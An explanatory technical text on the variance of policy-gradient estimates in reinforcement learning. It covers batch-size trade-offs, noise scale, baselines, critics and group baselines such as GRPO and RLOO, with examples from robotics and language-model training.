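In the two-action game, all the noise came from the policy's choices, but rewards can also vary by luck. If each reward in the single-choice version also varies by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 (ten times the gap between the actions), the number of trials needed rises by only 1%. The increase is small because the common level of 100 causes much more noise, and luck would matter far more if that level were removed.

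The starting situation adds noise too. Suppose half the trials start in an easy situation, where the two actions earn 150 and 151, and half in a hard one, where they earn 50 and 51. The second action is still better by one point in both, but the number of trials needed rises by a quarter, to about 200,000. Whichever action it took, a trial from the easy start moves the policy about three times as far as one from the hard start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason why crediting an action only with later rewards does not solve the main variance problem, since the same outcome should count for more if the situation was difficult.

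Cheng, Yan and Boots (2019), in *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods*, compared these sources of noise in a simulated cart that balances a pole for up to 1,000 decisions. They split the variance of the 100th decision's contribution to the gradient estimate into three parts: what happened before the decision, the choice of action, and what happened afterwards. While the policy was improving fastest, the last two parts were about equal, and each was about ten times the first. The simulated physics involved no chance and the starting positions were almost identical, so the policy's own choices caused nearly all the noise. On a real machine, gusts, slipping feet and worn gears would add to it.

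### Longer trials

Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, prove that the variance of a single-trial GPOMDP estimate is at most

4R²C²/(1 − γ)³

Here R is the largest possible size of a single reward (not the return) and C is the largest possible length of a score. Their version ends the trial after each decision with probability 1 − γ instead of giving later rewards less weight. This yields the same discounted return on average. A trial lasts 1/(1 − γ) decisions on average, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

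GPOMDP multiplies each reward by the sum of all scores so far. Scores vary in sign and partly cancel, so a sum of H scores has a typical size proportional to √H. A trial of H decisions adds up H such products, which hardly cancel because neighbouring sums share most of their scores. The total is therefore of the order of H√H, and the variance, which depends on the square of the total, is of the order of H³.

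Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 thus multiplies the bound by 1,000. If the variance grew as fast as the bound, reaching the same precision would take 1,000 times as many trials, and each trial would be ten times as long.

The variance can come close to this worst-case bound even in an ordinary-looking task. Suppose every decision earns a reward of exactly 1 and every score is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. All actions are equally good, so there is nothing to learn, but with γ = 0.99 the variance is about 500,000, half the bound of 1,000,000. Peters and Schaal use a similar example to show that the variance of REINFORCE can grow with at least the third power of the horizon. If the only reward is a grade of fixed size at the end, the variance grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of decisions.

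Continuing a trial after discounting has made rewards negligible adds more noise to REINFORCE than to GPOMDP, because REINFORCE still multiplies the return by the scores of late actions. Papini and colleagues' bound on the variance of REINFORCE grows in proportion to the length of such trials, while the GPOMDP bound in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) levels off. With γ = 0.99 and the same limit on the scores, the REINFORCE bound is five times the GPOMDP bound for trials of 500 decisions, and fifty times for trials of 5,000.

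All these bounds assume that rewards have a maximum size. In control problems, the penalty often grows with the square of the distance from the target and has no limit. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the exact variance for four simple systems of this kind. As trials got longer, the variance levelled off if the policy damped disturbances, rose roughly as a power of trial length if disturbances neither shrank nor grew, and rose exponentially if the policy let them grow. A controller that cannot yet keep its machine steady may therefore need short trials to learn anything.

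### Narrow exploration

Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions. A common design is a *Gaussian policy*, which draws each action from a bell curve around a preferred value. Peters and Schaal, for example, add a small random amount to the acceleration that the policy requests from a robot's joint. Let m be the preferred value and w the width (standard deviation) of the bell curve. The action is then m + wx, where x is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, and the score for m is

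(action − m)/w² = x/w

Halving the width doubles the typical score. If the returns vary as much as before, the variance of the estimate quadruples. A small width has the same drawback as a small h in finite differences.

Imagine an Aibo that draws its stride setting from such a bell curve before each walk. The average speed is 250 mm/s, and the slope and the scatter of single walks are as before (4 mm/s per centimetre and 10 mm/s). The number of walks after which the gradient is twice its standard error depends on the width:

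| Width w (cm) | Walks needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600,000 |
| 0.5 | 63,000 |
| 1 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 3,900 |

A central difference with h = 1 cm reaches the same random error in about 26 walks. It subtracts one speed from the other, which cancels the 250 mm/s they share, whereas plain REINFORCE multiplies the whole speed by a random score. At a width of 1 cm, REINFORCE's better rate would make up for this only after several billion walks.

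Unlike a large h, a large w does not bias the estimate, because J here is the value of the policy with its random variation included. But a robot that varies its stride a lot walks badly, and the best setting for a highly variable policy may not be the best for a steady one. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* considers learning with random actions and then switching the randomness off. It shows that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the width.

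When there are only a few actions to choose from, exploring too little can shrink the gradient instead of raising the variance. Papini and colleagues show that the scores of the usual *softmax* policies, of which the two-action policy is the simplest case, are bounded. If the two-action policy already picks the better action 99% of the time, the variance of a single-trial estimate falls from 2,525 to 99, but the gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, and the number of trials needed rises from 160,000 to about 4 million. Lower variance therefore doesn't always mean that fewer trials are needed. *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator* (2019) found something similar with Gaussian policies: the effect of exploration on the variance did not fully explain its effect on learning.

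Han and Yang therefore divide the variance by the squared length of the gradient. The number of trials needed to make the gradient twice its standard error is four times this ratio. For a linear system with a single decision, the ratio grows as (spread of starting situations ÷ exploration width)² when the starting situations vary much more than the actions. Halving the exploration width or doubling the spread of starting situations then quadruples the number of trials needed.

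Learning tends to make exploration narrower. Random variation around a good action usually lowers the reward, so if the width of that variation is a parameter, the gradient points towards reducing it. Peters and Schaal note that ordinary policy gradients reduce it very fast, so learning slows while the policy is still far from the best one. In Han and Yang's linear problems, the best policy has no randomness, so the ratio of noise to gradient grows without limit as the policy approaches it. Learning converged smoothly with exact gradients, but with gradients estimated from trials it went well at first and then oscillated near the optimum.

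In one of Han and Yang's small simulated systems, a single noisy update near the optimum sharply reduced the policy's width. This made the next estimates even noisier, and performance collapsed. A larger batch only delayed the collapse, while exact gradients avoided it. One countermeasure is to add a reward for randomness (*entropy regularisation*), which gives the width a target above zero. Han and Yang warn that noisy updates can still push the width far below that target, and the policy can then become unstable again.

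## How many trials make the direction reliable, and do working systems run that many?

Working systems usually run far fewer trials per update than an accurate gradient estimate requires. Many still learn, because the errors of successive small steps partly cancel. How far a batch falls short depends on the definition of reliability.

### Three standards of reliability

Here g is the true gradient ∇J(θ), and ν is the typical length of the error in a single-trial estimate, so ν² is the variance V from the first section. An estimate from N independent trials is off by about ν/√N. The examples below assume that ν is 20 times ‖g‖. The ratio was much higher, about 200, for plain REINFORCE in the game with rewards of 100 and 101.

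The weakest standard is that the estimate ĝ lies within 90° of g. Baxter and colleagues point out that this is enough for a small step to improve the policy. A short step α along ĝ changes J by about α times the inner product of g and ĝ (the sum of the products of their matching entries), which is positive exactly when the angle between them is below 90°.

To find a sufficient number of trials, write the estimate as g + e, where e is the error. The angle can reach 90° only if e is at least as long as g, because a shorter error cannot cancel the uphill part. The average of ‖e‖² is ν²/N. Chebyshev's inequality then says that ‖e‖² reaches ‖g‖² in at most a fraction ν²/(N‖g‖²) of batches, since any larger fraction would by itself push the average above ν²/N. Keeping this fraction below δ requires

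N ≥ ν²/(δ‖g‖²)

With a ratio of 20 and δ = 5%, this gives 400/0.05 = 8,000 trials.

The bound is cautious because it holds for every distribution of errors, including those in which rare disasters account for most of the variance. If the errors follow a bell curve and the policy has a single parameter, about 1,080 trials are enough. With more parameters, most of the error is perpendicular to the gradient g and can't reverse the estimate's direction. If the error spreads evenly over 100 parameters, only a hundredth of the variance lies along g, and about 11 trials are enough. In a large network, an estimate can therefore be within 90° of the gradient nearly every time and still be almost perpendicular to it.

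*Cosine similarity* is a more informative standard. It is the inner product divided by both lengths, which gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. When noise spreads evenly over many parameters, e is almost perpendicular to g, so g and e form two sides of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the estimate. By Pythagoras, the estimate has length √(‖g‖² + ν²/N), and dividing ‖g‖ by this length gives

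cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + ν²/(N‖g‖²))

The strictest standard is the ratio of the error's length to the gradient's length, ν/(√N‖g‖). It matters when the program uses the length of the estimate to decide how far to move, which many programs don't do. Kohl and Stone's program gave every step the same length. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that popular optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale gradients before applying them, also largely ignore the length.

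For a ratio of 20, the numbers are:

| Trials N | Cosine | Angle | Error ÷ gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 84° | 10 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 63° | 2 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 45° | 1 |
| 1,600 | 0.89 | 27° | 0.5 |
| 8,000 | 0.98 | 13° | 0.22 |
| 40,000 | 0.995 | 6° | 0.1 |

The previous section counted trials until the gradient was twice its standard error, which corresponds to the row for 1,600.

Every entry depends on N and on the ratio ν²/‖g‖², which is 400 here. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, call this ratio the *gradient noise scale*. It is the batch size at which the error has the same length as the gradient.

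### Deciding when to stop sampling

The noise scale usually rises as the policy nears a peak. If ‖g‖ falls to a tenth of its former value and ν stays the same, the noise scale rises a hundredfold, and the Chebyshev bound goes from 8,000 trials to 800,000. At the peak, the gradient is zero, so it has no direction to estimate. McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest efficient batch typically grew at least tenfold during training, so a batch size that suits the end of learning wastes trials at the start.

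One remedy is to keep adding trials until the measured variance is low enough. Let v be the variance of the single-trial estimates collected so far, added up over all parameters. A stopping rule based on the Chebyshev bound is

v/N ≤ δ(‖ĝ‖² − v/N)

The subtraction on the right is necessary because noise lengthens the estimate. The average of ‖ĝ‖² is ‖g‖² + ν²/N, so the estimate would have some length even if the true gradient were zero. When several processors share a batch, McCandlish and colleagues use the same relation to find the noise scale with almost no extra computation, by comparing the lengths of the processors' separate estimates with the length of their average.

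*History-Gradient Aided Batch Size Adaptation for Variance Reduced Algorithms* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes setting the batch size in inverse proportion to the average squared length of the gradient estimates from the preceding stage of training. A fixed maximum stops the batch from growing without limit near a peak. This method avoids the repeated checks used in earlier schemes, which test a variance condition and enlarge the batch if it fails. In experiments that included reinforcement learning, it sped up several algorithms that otherwise took a large batch at the start of every stage.

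A stopping rule depends on an accurate estimate of the variance. Han and Yang warn that estimating the ratio of noise to gradient accurately can take a prohibitive number of trials, and that estimates from modest samples can mislead. If crashes are rare and none has happened yet, the measured variance is too low and sampling stops too early. Checking after every trial also makes it more likely that the rule will be satisfied by chance. Requiring a minimum number of trials and checking less often reduce both risks.

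Waiting for an accurate gradient before changing the policy can speed up learning. Baxter and colleagues compared a version of GPOMDP that changed the parameters after every decision with one that first estimated the gradient accurately enough, then searched along it for the best point. The search looked for where the slope changes sign, because comparing average rewards near the maximum is much more vulnerable to noise. On a problem with three possible situations, the version with the search found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 100 decisions, about a tenth of what the other version took. It also learned to steer a simulated puck to a target, while the version with constant updates was slower and did not reliably find a good policy. Baxter and colleagues attributed the difference on the small problem to the search making fuller use of each gradient.

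### The Humanoid measurements of 2018

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured how accurate the gradients were in PPO and its predecessor TRPO, two methods that researchers were using successfully. Both limit how much one update can change a policy. The hardest task was Humanoid, in which a simulated human-like body learns to walk. Standard implementations used about 2,000 *state-action pairs* per update, where a pair is a decision and the situation in which the policy made it.

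The team froze policies at several stages of training and estimated each policy's gradient ten times from fresh trials. They used an estimate from ten million pairs in place of the true gradient. With 2,000 pairs, the ten estimates agreed poorly with one another and with this reference, and their average cosine with the reference was sometimes zero or negative. Agreement got worse as training went on, though it was somewhat better on two simpler walking robots. The agents still kept improving throughout. Their rewards were far below the maximum, so being near a peak doesn't explain the weak signal.

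Two thousand pairs contain less information than 2,000 independent pairs would, because decisions in the same trial depend on one another. A Humanoid trial can last 1,000 decisions, so once the body no longer falls, 2,000 pairs may come from only two or three trials. Ilyas and colleagues note that the number of complete trials per update drops during training because trials get longer.

Two unbiased estimates of the true gradient g with independent errors have an inner product of ‖g‖² on average, and their cosine is about 1/(1 + ν²/(N‖g‖²)). This is the square of the cosine between either estimate and g. If repeated estimates have an average cosine of 0.04 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.2 with g. Repeating a batch can therefore check reliability without millions of reference trials, but it can't reveal a bias that the estimates share.

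Noise also distorted the apparent shape of J. Ilyas and colleagues measured the reward of Humanoid policies at points along an update direction and a random direction. With few trials per point, the landscape looked jagged and good points were impossible to tell from bad ones, but with many trials it was fairly smooth.

PPO and TRPO maximise a *surrogate objective*, a substitute for J calculated from the latest batch. Early in training, updates that raised the surrogate generally raised the true reward as well. Later in training, with the usual number of samples, they often lowered it. Using several orders of magnitude more samples brought TRPO's updates much closer to the direction that increases the true reward, but PPO's updates still lowered it.

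These methods also reduce noise with learned predictors of return, or *value networks*, which fitted their training targets well but missed the true values by about 50%. A predictor fitted to five million pairs from the current policy reduced the noise much more than the ordinary network did. With 2,000 pairs per gradient estimate, the ordinary network made the estimates agree only slightly better than using no predictor, yet agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward. Small gains in accuracy can evidently add up over many updates.

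### Why noisy directions still lead uphill

Suppose a program makes 100 updates, each based on four trials, with steps so short that the gradient barely changes along the way. The steps' components along the gradient add up, while their independent errors partly cancel. With a noise scale of 400, each step has a cosine of 0.10 with the gradient, but the sum of the 100 steps has a cosine of 0.71, the same as one update based on 400 trials.

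The first section's formula for the guaranteed average gain from a noisy update shows what this means for progress. With L again the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance moved, the step size that makes this gain largest is

α = (1/L) × 1/(1 + ν²/(N‖g‖²))

and the gain at that step size is

(‖g‖²/2L) × 1/(1 + ν²/(N‖g‖²))

The first factor is the gain from the best update with an exact gradient. The second, the squared cosine, is the fraction of that gain that remains with N trials. McCandlish and colleagues derive a gain of the same form. When N is far below the noise scale, doubling N almost doubles the gain per update, so two small updates achieve about as much as one update with twice as many trials. When N equals the noise scale, the gain is half the maximum, and extra trials beyond that point add little.

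With a noise scale of 400, 8,000 trials could produce any of the following results. Gain is measured relative to the best single update with an exact gradient, and the calculation assumes that the slope, curvature and noise stay constant.

| Trials per update | Updates | Gain per update | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.0099 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.20 | 16 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 |
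| 8,000 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Spending the whole budget on one reliable direction makes about a twentieth as much progress as spreading it over 2,000 unreliable ones. The number of trials per unit of progress is proportional to N plus the noise scale. *Two Clocks* (2026) derives the same relation for language models when the step size is tuned for each batch size.

That tuning is essential because, with four trials per update, the best step is about a hundredth as long as with an exact gradient. Updating the parameters after every few trials also takes more time, which may matter more than the trials themselves if they are quick.

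Noise does harm only in directions where J curves, as Dailey and colleagues found for evolution strategies. McCandlish and colleagues therefore give a second version of the noise scale that weights noise and gradient by curvature. They mostly used the simpler ratio because it is easier to measure and usually differs from the weighted one by only a small factor. To test the simpler ratio, they trained systems at many batch sizes, tuning the step size for each. It predicted the largest efficient batch, which ranged from 20 images to more than 10 million game observations, to within about a factor of ten.

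Their tests included seven Atari games, where the trade-off between batch size and number of updates generally followed the theory, with some deviations at very small batches. The five-a-side version of the battle game Dota 2 had the largest noise scale, at least 10 million observations. The noise scale was lower in the one-against-one version, which confines play to part of the map. The researchers suspect that gradients vary more in team play because it has a greater variety of situations. They didn't have enough computing power to measure the full trade-off for team play, so they measured only its noise scale.

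### Measurements from 2026

Wei and colleagues ran a more exact version of the Humanoid test on two simpler simulated tasks: Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, a flat running robot with a policy of 5,772 parameters. They computed each reference gradient from about two million complete trials. They then estimated the noise scale from large batches, predicted the cosine at six smaller batch sizes, and compared the predictions with measurements. The median error was 0.015 for Pendulum and 0.003 for HalfCheetah. The cosine formula is thus a good guide in these tasks if it is corrected for bias. Wei and colleagues make this correction by multiplying the formula's result by the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient, which limits the predicted cosine however many trials are run.

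Longer trials made the direction much harder to find. For a GRPO estimator, which subtracts the average return of a group of trials from the same starting situation, the noise scales were:

| Decisions per trial | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

With 200 decisions per trial, the gradient estimate from a batch of 1,024 HalfCheetah trials has a cosine of about 0.45 with the true gradient, and reaching 0.9 would take about 17,000 trials. Both figures are for estimates that subtract the group average to reduce noise. For an untrained Pendulum policy with five decisions per trial, the noise scale was 10 with this subtraction and about 70,000 without it.

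For language models, where one trial is one complete response, computing a near-exact gradient at every stage of training is impractical. Measuring how the length of the gradient estimate changes with the number of responses, N, takes less computation and indicates how noisy the estimate is. When noise dominates, the length, √(‖g‖² + ν²/N), falls almost in proportion to 1/√N, and it levels off once the batch approaches the noise scale. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, used this method at the Chinese technology company Tencent while training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. As the batch grew from 512 to 8,192 responses, the length fell as N to the power −0.47, close to the −0.5 expected from pure noise. From 16,384 to 32,768 responses it fell by only 18%, compared with the 29% expected from pure noise.

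Putting the 18% drop into the length formula gives a noise scale of roughly 30,000 responses. With that noise scale, the formula predicts a power of −0.46 over the smaller batches, which fits the measurement well. By this rough calculation, an update based on 1,024 responses has a cosine of only about 0.18 with the true gradient.

The model still learned, and as the theory predicts, it learned about equally well per response at every batch size from 512 to 8,192, though not at the two largest sizes. To get equal progress, the Tencent team increased the step size with the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses without changing the step size, reaching the same accuracy took 67% more responses. Their optimiser, Adam, largely ignores the length of the gradient, so the gain from a short step is roughly proportional to step size times cosine. In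 the noisy range the cosine grows as √N. If the step size also grows as √N, the gain grows as N, so the gain per response stays about the same.

Wei and colleagues' own language model runs show how far a very noisy direction can go. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO for up to 800 updates at each batch size and then averaged its accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Responses per update | Accuracy |
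|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% |
| 4 | 40.3% |
| 16 | 43.3% |
| 64 | 44.9% |
| 256 | 46.5% |
| 1,024 | 48.3% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% |

Four responses per update were enough for most of the improvement, though some of it may have come from learning to present answers in the required form. Increasing the batch to 1,024 responses added eight percentage points, and increasing it to 4,096 added nothing more. Agents that carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer needed larger batches. After 200 updates, their average score rose from 18% to 29% with 128 trials per update, 33% with 512 and 39% with 2,048. The benefit of larger batches showed no sign of levelling off, but the experiment had only one training run per batch size.

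Agents need more trials partly because many of their actions hardly affect the outcome. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) give the example of a programming agent that has decided to look at a failed test and can either run the test again or read a saved log. If both choices lead to success equally often, that turn contributes nothing to the average gradient. But GRPO multiplies the scores of all turns by the same grade, so the turn still adds noise. If a task gets longer only because routine turns are added, the number of trials required therefore grows roughly in proportion to its length. In a simulated game with an adjustable share of important turns, this theory accounted for 99.9% of the variation in how much crediting each turn separately reduced the noise.

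Other trials add neither signal nor noise. *SPEED-RL* (2025) points out that the gradient is zero for a problem the model always or never solves. Even when the model sometimes succeeds, all the responses in a small group may get the same grade, and then GRPO gets no gradient from that group. At a success rate of 5%, this happens to about two thirds of groups of eight. The batch size can therefore overstate how many responses affect an update.

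*GradAlign* (2026) measured how repeatable gradient comparisons are for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method scores training problems by how similar their gradients are to those of a separate set of problems. Two sets of scores, each calculated from fresh responses, had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. This tests the scores rather than the gradient used in an update, but it shows that even hundreds of responses to one problem leave considerable noise. The researchers judged a correlation of 0.49 good enough for ranking problems.

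This noise is partly specific to reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) reports a much lower signal-to-noise ratio when a model learns from automatically graded answers than when it learns to imitate answers it is given.

### An average gain does not protect a single update

The argument for small batches concerns the average over many updates. For a policy with one parameter, a noise scale of 400 and bell-curve errors, 46% of updates based on four trials go in the wrong direction. This falls to 31% with 100 trials per update and 16% with 400. In the earlier budget of 8,000 trials, the plan with the highest expected total gain would make the policy worse in about 920 of its 2,000 updates. These mistakes are small because the steps are short, and the other updates more than make up for them.

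With many parameters and evenly spread noise, far fewer updates point in a direction that makes the policy worse. Real noise is often uneven, though, and one unusual trial can dominate a small batch. A temporary setback in a simulator wastes only computing time, but on a physical machine the worsened policy controls the next trial. Someone who needs every update to be an improvement therefore can't rely on later updates to correct a bad one.

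## How much noise can be removed without running more trials?

A good estimator can remove most of the noise from the general level of the returns and from the policy's random choices, but not the noise from randomness in the world. How much it removes in practice depends on how well the program can predict returns.

### Subtracting a baseline

With a baseline b, the estimate for one decision becomes (R − b) × score, which is the old estimate minus b × score. The average score is zero, so the subtracted part averages to zero as well. In symbols, with π(a) for the probability of action a in the current situation,

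Σ π(a) × b × ∇log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b∇1 = 0

So subtracting the baseline b leaves the average estimate unchanged, even if b is inaccurate. The first step takes b out of the sum, which is valid only if b is the same for every action. The baseline may therefore depend on the situation and on everything that happened before it, but not on the chosen action or its consequences.

The value of b does affect the variance. Variance is the average squared estimate minus the square of the average, and only the first part depends on b. Writing s for the length of the score, we have to minimise the average of (R − b)²s². Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

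b* = (average of Rs²) / (average of s²)

The baseline that minimizes variance, b*, is the average return with each trial weighted by the squared length of its score, s². Any other baseline b raises the variance by (b − b*)² times the average of s².

In the game with rewards of 100 and 101, both scores have length 0.5 when the policy picks each action half the time, so b* is the plain average of the rewards, 100.5. The first action then gives a gradient estimate of (100 − 100.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, and the second gives (101 − 100.5) × 0.5 = 0.25. Every trial returns the true gradient, so one trial is enough, whereas plain REINFORCE needed 160,000.

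Suppose each reward also varies by luck, with a standard deviation of 10. The estimates then have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 10² × 0.25 = 25, so it takes 4 × 25/0.25² = 1,600 trials to make the gradient twice its standard error. No baseline can lower this number, because b can't depend on how the luck turns out. Comparing the two actions directly would take as many trials, since 800 of each give a standard error of half a point for a gap of one point.

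The baseline can be approximate. In this noisy version, a baseline that is off by 1 raises the number of trials needed by 1%, and one that is off by 10 doubles it.

Most programs use the average return as the baseline because it is easier to estimate than b*. The two can differ a lot when the policy strongly prefers one action. If the policy picks the better action 99% of the time, the rare action has a score 99 times as long, so b* is 100.01, while the average return is 100.99. When the rewards involve no luck, every trial with b* gives the exact gradient. Using the average return takes about 390 trials, compared with 4 million without a baseline.

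Baselines that depend on the situation remove more noise than a single number. When half the trials start in an easy situation (rewards of 150 and 151) and half in a hard one (50 and 51), a single baseline of 100.5 still leaves each estimate 25 too high or too low, so 40,000 trials are needed. Separate baselines of 150.5 and 50.5 make the estimate from every trial exact again. For the imaginary Aibo that varies its stride with a width of 1 cm, subtracting the average speed of 250 mm/s cuts the number of walks from 16,000 to 33, close to the 26 needed for a central difference.

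### Learned critics

A walking robot rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it can't keep a separate average return for each one. Instead, a *critic* V(s), usually a neural network, learns from past trials to predict the return from situation s. The observed return minus this prediction estimates the *advantage* of the chosen action, which is how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. A poor critic used this way leaves more noise than a good one but adds no bias. Ilyas and colleagues found value networks to be off by about 50%, but these networks still improved learning greatly.

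A critic can also take the place of observed returns. After an action, the program records the next reward r and the new situation s′, and uses the critic's prediction for everything that follows. The resulting estimate of the advantage is the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This removes all the noise from later decisions, but the critic's errors now affect the gradient estimate. Suppose two actions bring the same immediate reward but lead to situations worth 60 and 50, and the critic predicts 55 for both. Then δ is the same for both actions, and the estimated gradient is zero on average, no matter how many trials the program runs.

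*Generalised advantage estimation* is a compromise that adds up the errors from successive decisions with shrinking weights:

δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

As Shen and colleagues explain, λ = 0 keeps only the first error, so the estimate has little noise but possibly much bias. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the observed return minus V(s), which is unbiased but noisy. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, an error 50 decisions later has 8% of the first error's weight, so the estimate largely misses delayed consequences that the critic didn't predict. Cheng and colleagues warn that the trade-off needs careful tuning and that the bias can make learning diverge.

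### Control variates for whole trials

Statisticians call the general technique a *control variate*. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity X, they use another quantity Y that rises and falls with X and whose average is easy to calculate. X − (Y − average of Y) has the same average as X, and less variance if Y follows X closely. A baseline is a control variate with Y = b × score, which has an average of zero.

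Even a perfect baseline leaves noise from the policy's later choices. In the version of the game with ten choices per trial, a baseline of 100.5 for every reward still to come cuts the number of trials from 620,000 to two. A second trial is still needed because the estimate multiplies the score of each choice by the random outcome of later choices. In Cheng and colleagues' simulated cart, what happened after an action caused about as much noise as the choice of action, so a perfect correction for the chosen action would leave about half the noise.

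They also correct for every later choice. Let Q(s, a) be a critic's prediction of the return after action a in situation s. At each later decision, the program takes Q for the chosen action and subtracts the average of Q over all the actions the policy might have chosen. The difference is the predicted luck of that choice, and the program subtracts it from the return before multiplying by the earlier score. Suppose a robot takes a good step and then happens to make a poor turn, for which Q is 10 points below the average. The correction adds the 10 points back, so they don't count against the step.

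The program can calculate these averages because it has the policy's probabilities. The luck averages to zero, so the correction is unbiased even if Q is wrong. Correcting for gusts or slipping feet in the same way would require the probabilities of the next situation, which nobody knows. If the world has no randomness and Q is exact, the only noise left comes from differences between the situations in which the policy acts.

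Cheng and colleagues tested this on the cart with trials of up to 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 decisions, using five trials per update. Learning was generally fastest with the whole-trial correction, slower with a correction for the current action only, and slowest with an ordinary baseline. The differences grew with the length of the trial. But the test favoured the method, because the simulated physics had no randomness and the critic learned from plenty of extra data from a second simulator with slightly wrong physical settings. On a real machine, the benefit would depend on having such a simulator or some other source of good predictions.

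### Group baselines for language models

A critic for a language model is usually about as large as the model itself, so using one roughly doubles the memory and computation. Shen and colleagues add that such critics are hard to train when the only reward is a right-or-wrong grade at the end. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids the critic by having the model answer each *prompt* (a problem or instruction) several times and using the group's mean reward as the baseline. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and three of eight are right, the mean is 0.375. The program then multiplies the score of each right answer by 0.625 and that of each wrong one by −0.375.

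This baseline breaks the rule of independence because the mean includes the answer's own reward. The *leave-one-out* variant, RLOO, uses the mean of the other seven answers, which gives 0.714 and −0.429. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that subtracting the full mean always gives (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out result, where G is the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, the gradient estimate on average has the right direction but is an eighth too short, which a slightly larger step size corrects.

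A group baseline is itself noisy. The mean of G − 1 rewards has 1/(G − 1) times the variance of a single reward, which increases the noise among answers to one prompt by about the same fraction. The increase is about 100% with two answers per prompt and about 14% with eight.

For a prompt with success rate p, the probability that all the answers in a group score alike, which leaves GRPO without a signal, is

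p^G + (1 − p)^G

A group of eight answers gives no signal when all are right or all are wrong. This happens less than 1% of the time at a success rate of 50%, 43% of the time at 90%, and 92% of the time at 1%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula for this probability to the recorded success rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal.

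DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, generates extra groups and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this selection biases the advantage estimates. For a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time, the true advantage of a right answer is 0.01. In a mixed group of eight, at least one answer is wrong, so the estimated advantage of a right answer is at least 0.125. The zero estimates from the discarded groups would have balanced these overestimates.

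### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides each difference from the mean by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. If k of G answers are right, Bay and Yearick show that the resulting update for the prompt is exactly

σ × (average score of right answers − average score of wrong answers)

with σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Without the division, a variant known as Dr. GRPO, the factor is σ². A group with one right answer in eight then has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 66% with the division.

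Dividing therefore shifts learning towards very hard and very easy prompts. With large groups, the program maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which is steepest near 0 and 1, instead of the average success rate p. On Big-Math, the share of the gradient that comes from these prompts grows from 13.9% to 24.7%.

The division can also magnify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the squared error of the divided estimate. This limit is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance, so prompts whose answers nearly all get similar scores produce especially noisy updates. In the experiments of *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), leaving out the division made training more stable when rewards were highly concentrated, and otherwise made little difference.

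In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division as a way to choose step sizes. They prove that, for a simplified policy, the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most proportional to its reward variance. Prompts with little variance therefore have low curvature and allow longer steps, which the division provides. The division improved results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mainly in the middle of training, when reward variances differed most between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, results with and without it were statistically indistinguishable.

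### More prompts or more answers per prompt?

Groups use up answers that could have gone to other prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, calculate what this costs. Take a budget of B answers with m per prompt, and let Σw be the covariance of single-answer gradient estimates for the same prompt, and Σb the covariance of the true gradients of different prompts. (A covariance matrix lists the variance of every slope and how their errors move together.) Averaging m answers reduces the first part to Σw/m but leaves the second unchanged. The batch then averages over B/m prompts, which gives a total covariance of

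(Σw/m + Σb) ÷ (B/m) = Σw/B + mΣb/B

More answers per prompt only increase the second term, so if a good baseline is available from elsewhere, the best choice is m = 1, with each answer to a different prompt.

Choi and colleagues checked this on a 7-billion-parameter model, using baselines calculated in advance from other answers. With the same total number of answers, m = 8 gave a higher variance than m = 1 at every update. The gap was wider for prompts from several domains than for mathematics prompts alone. The team inferred the variance from the optimiser's running averages, which give only a proxy for the true value.

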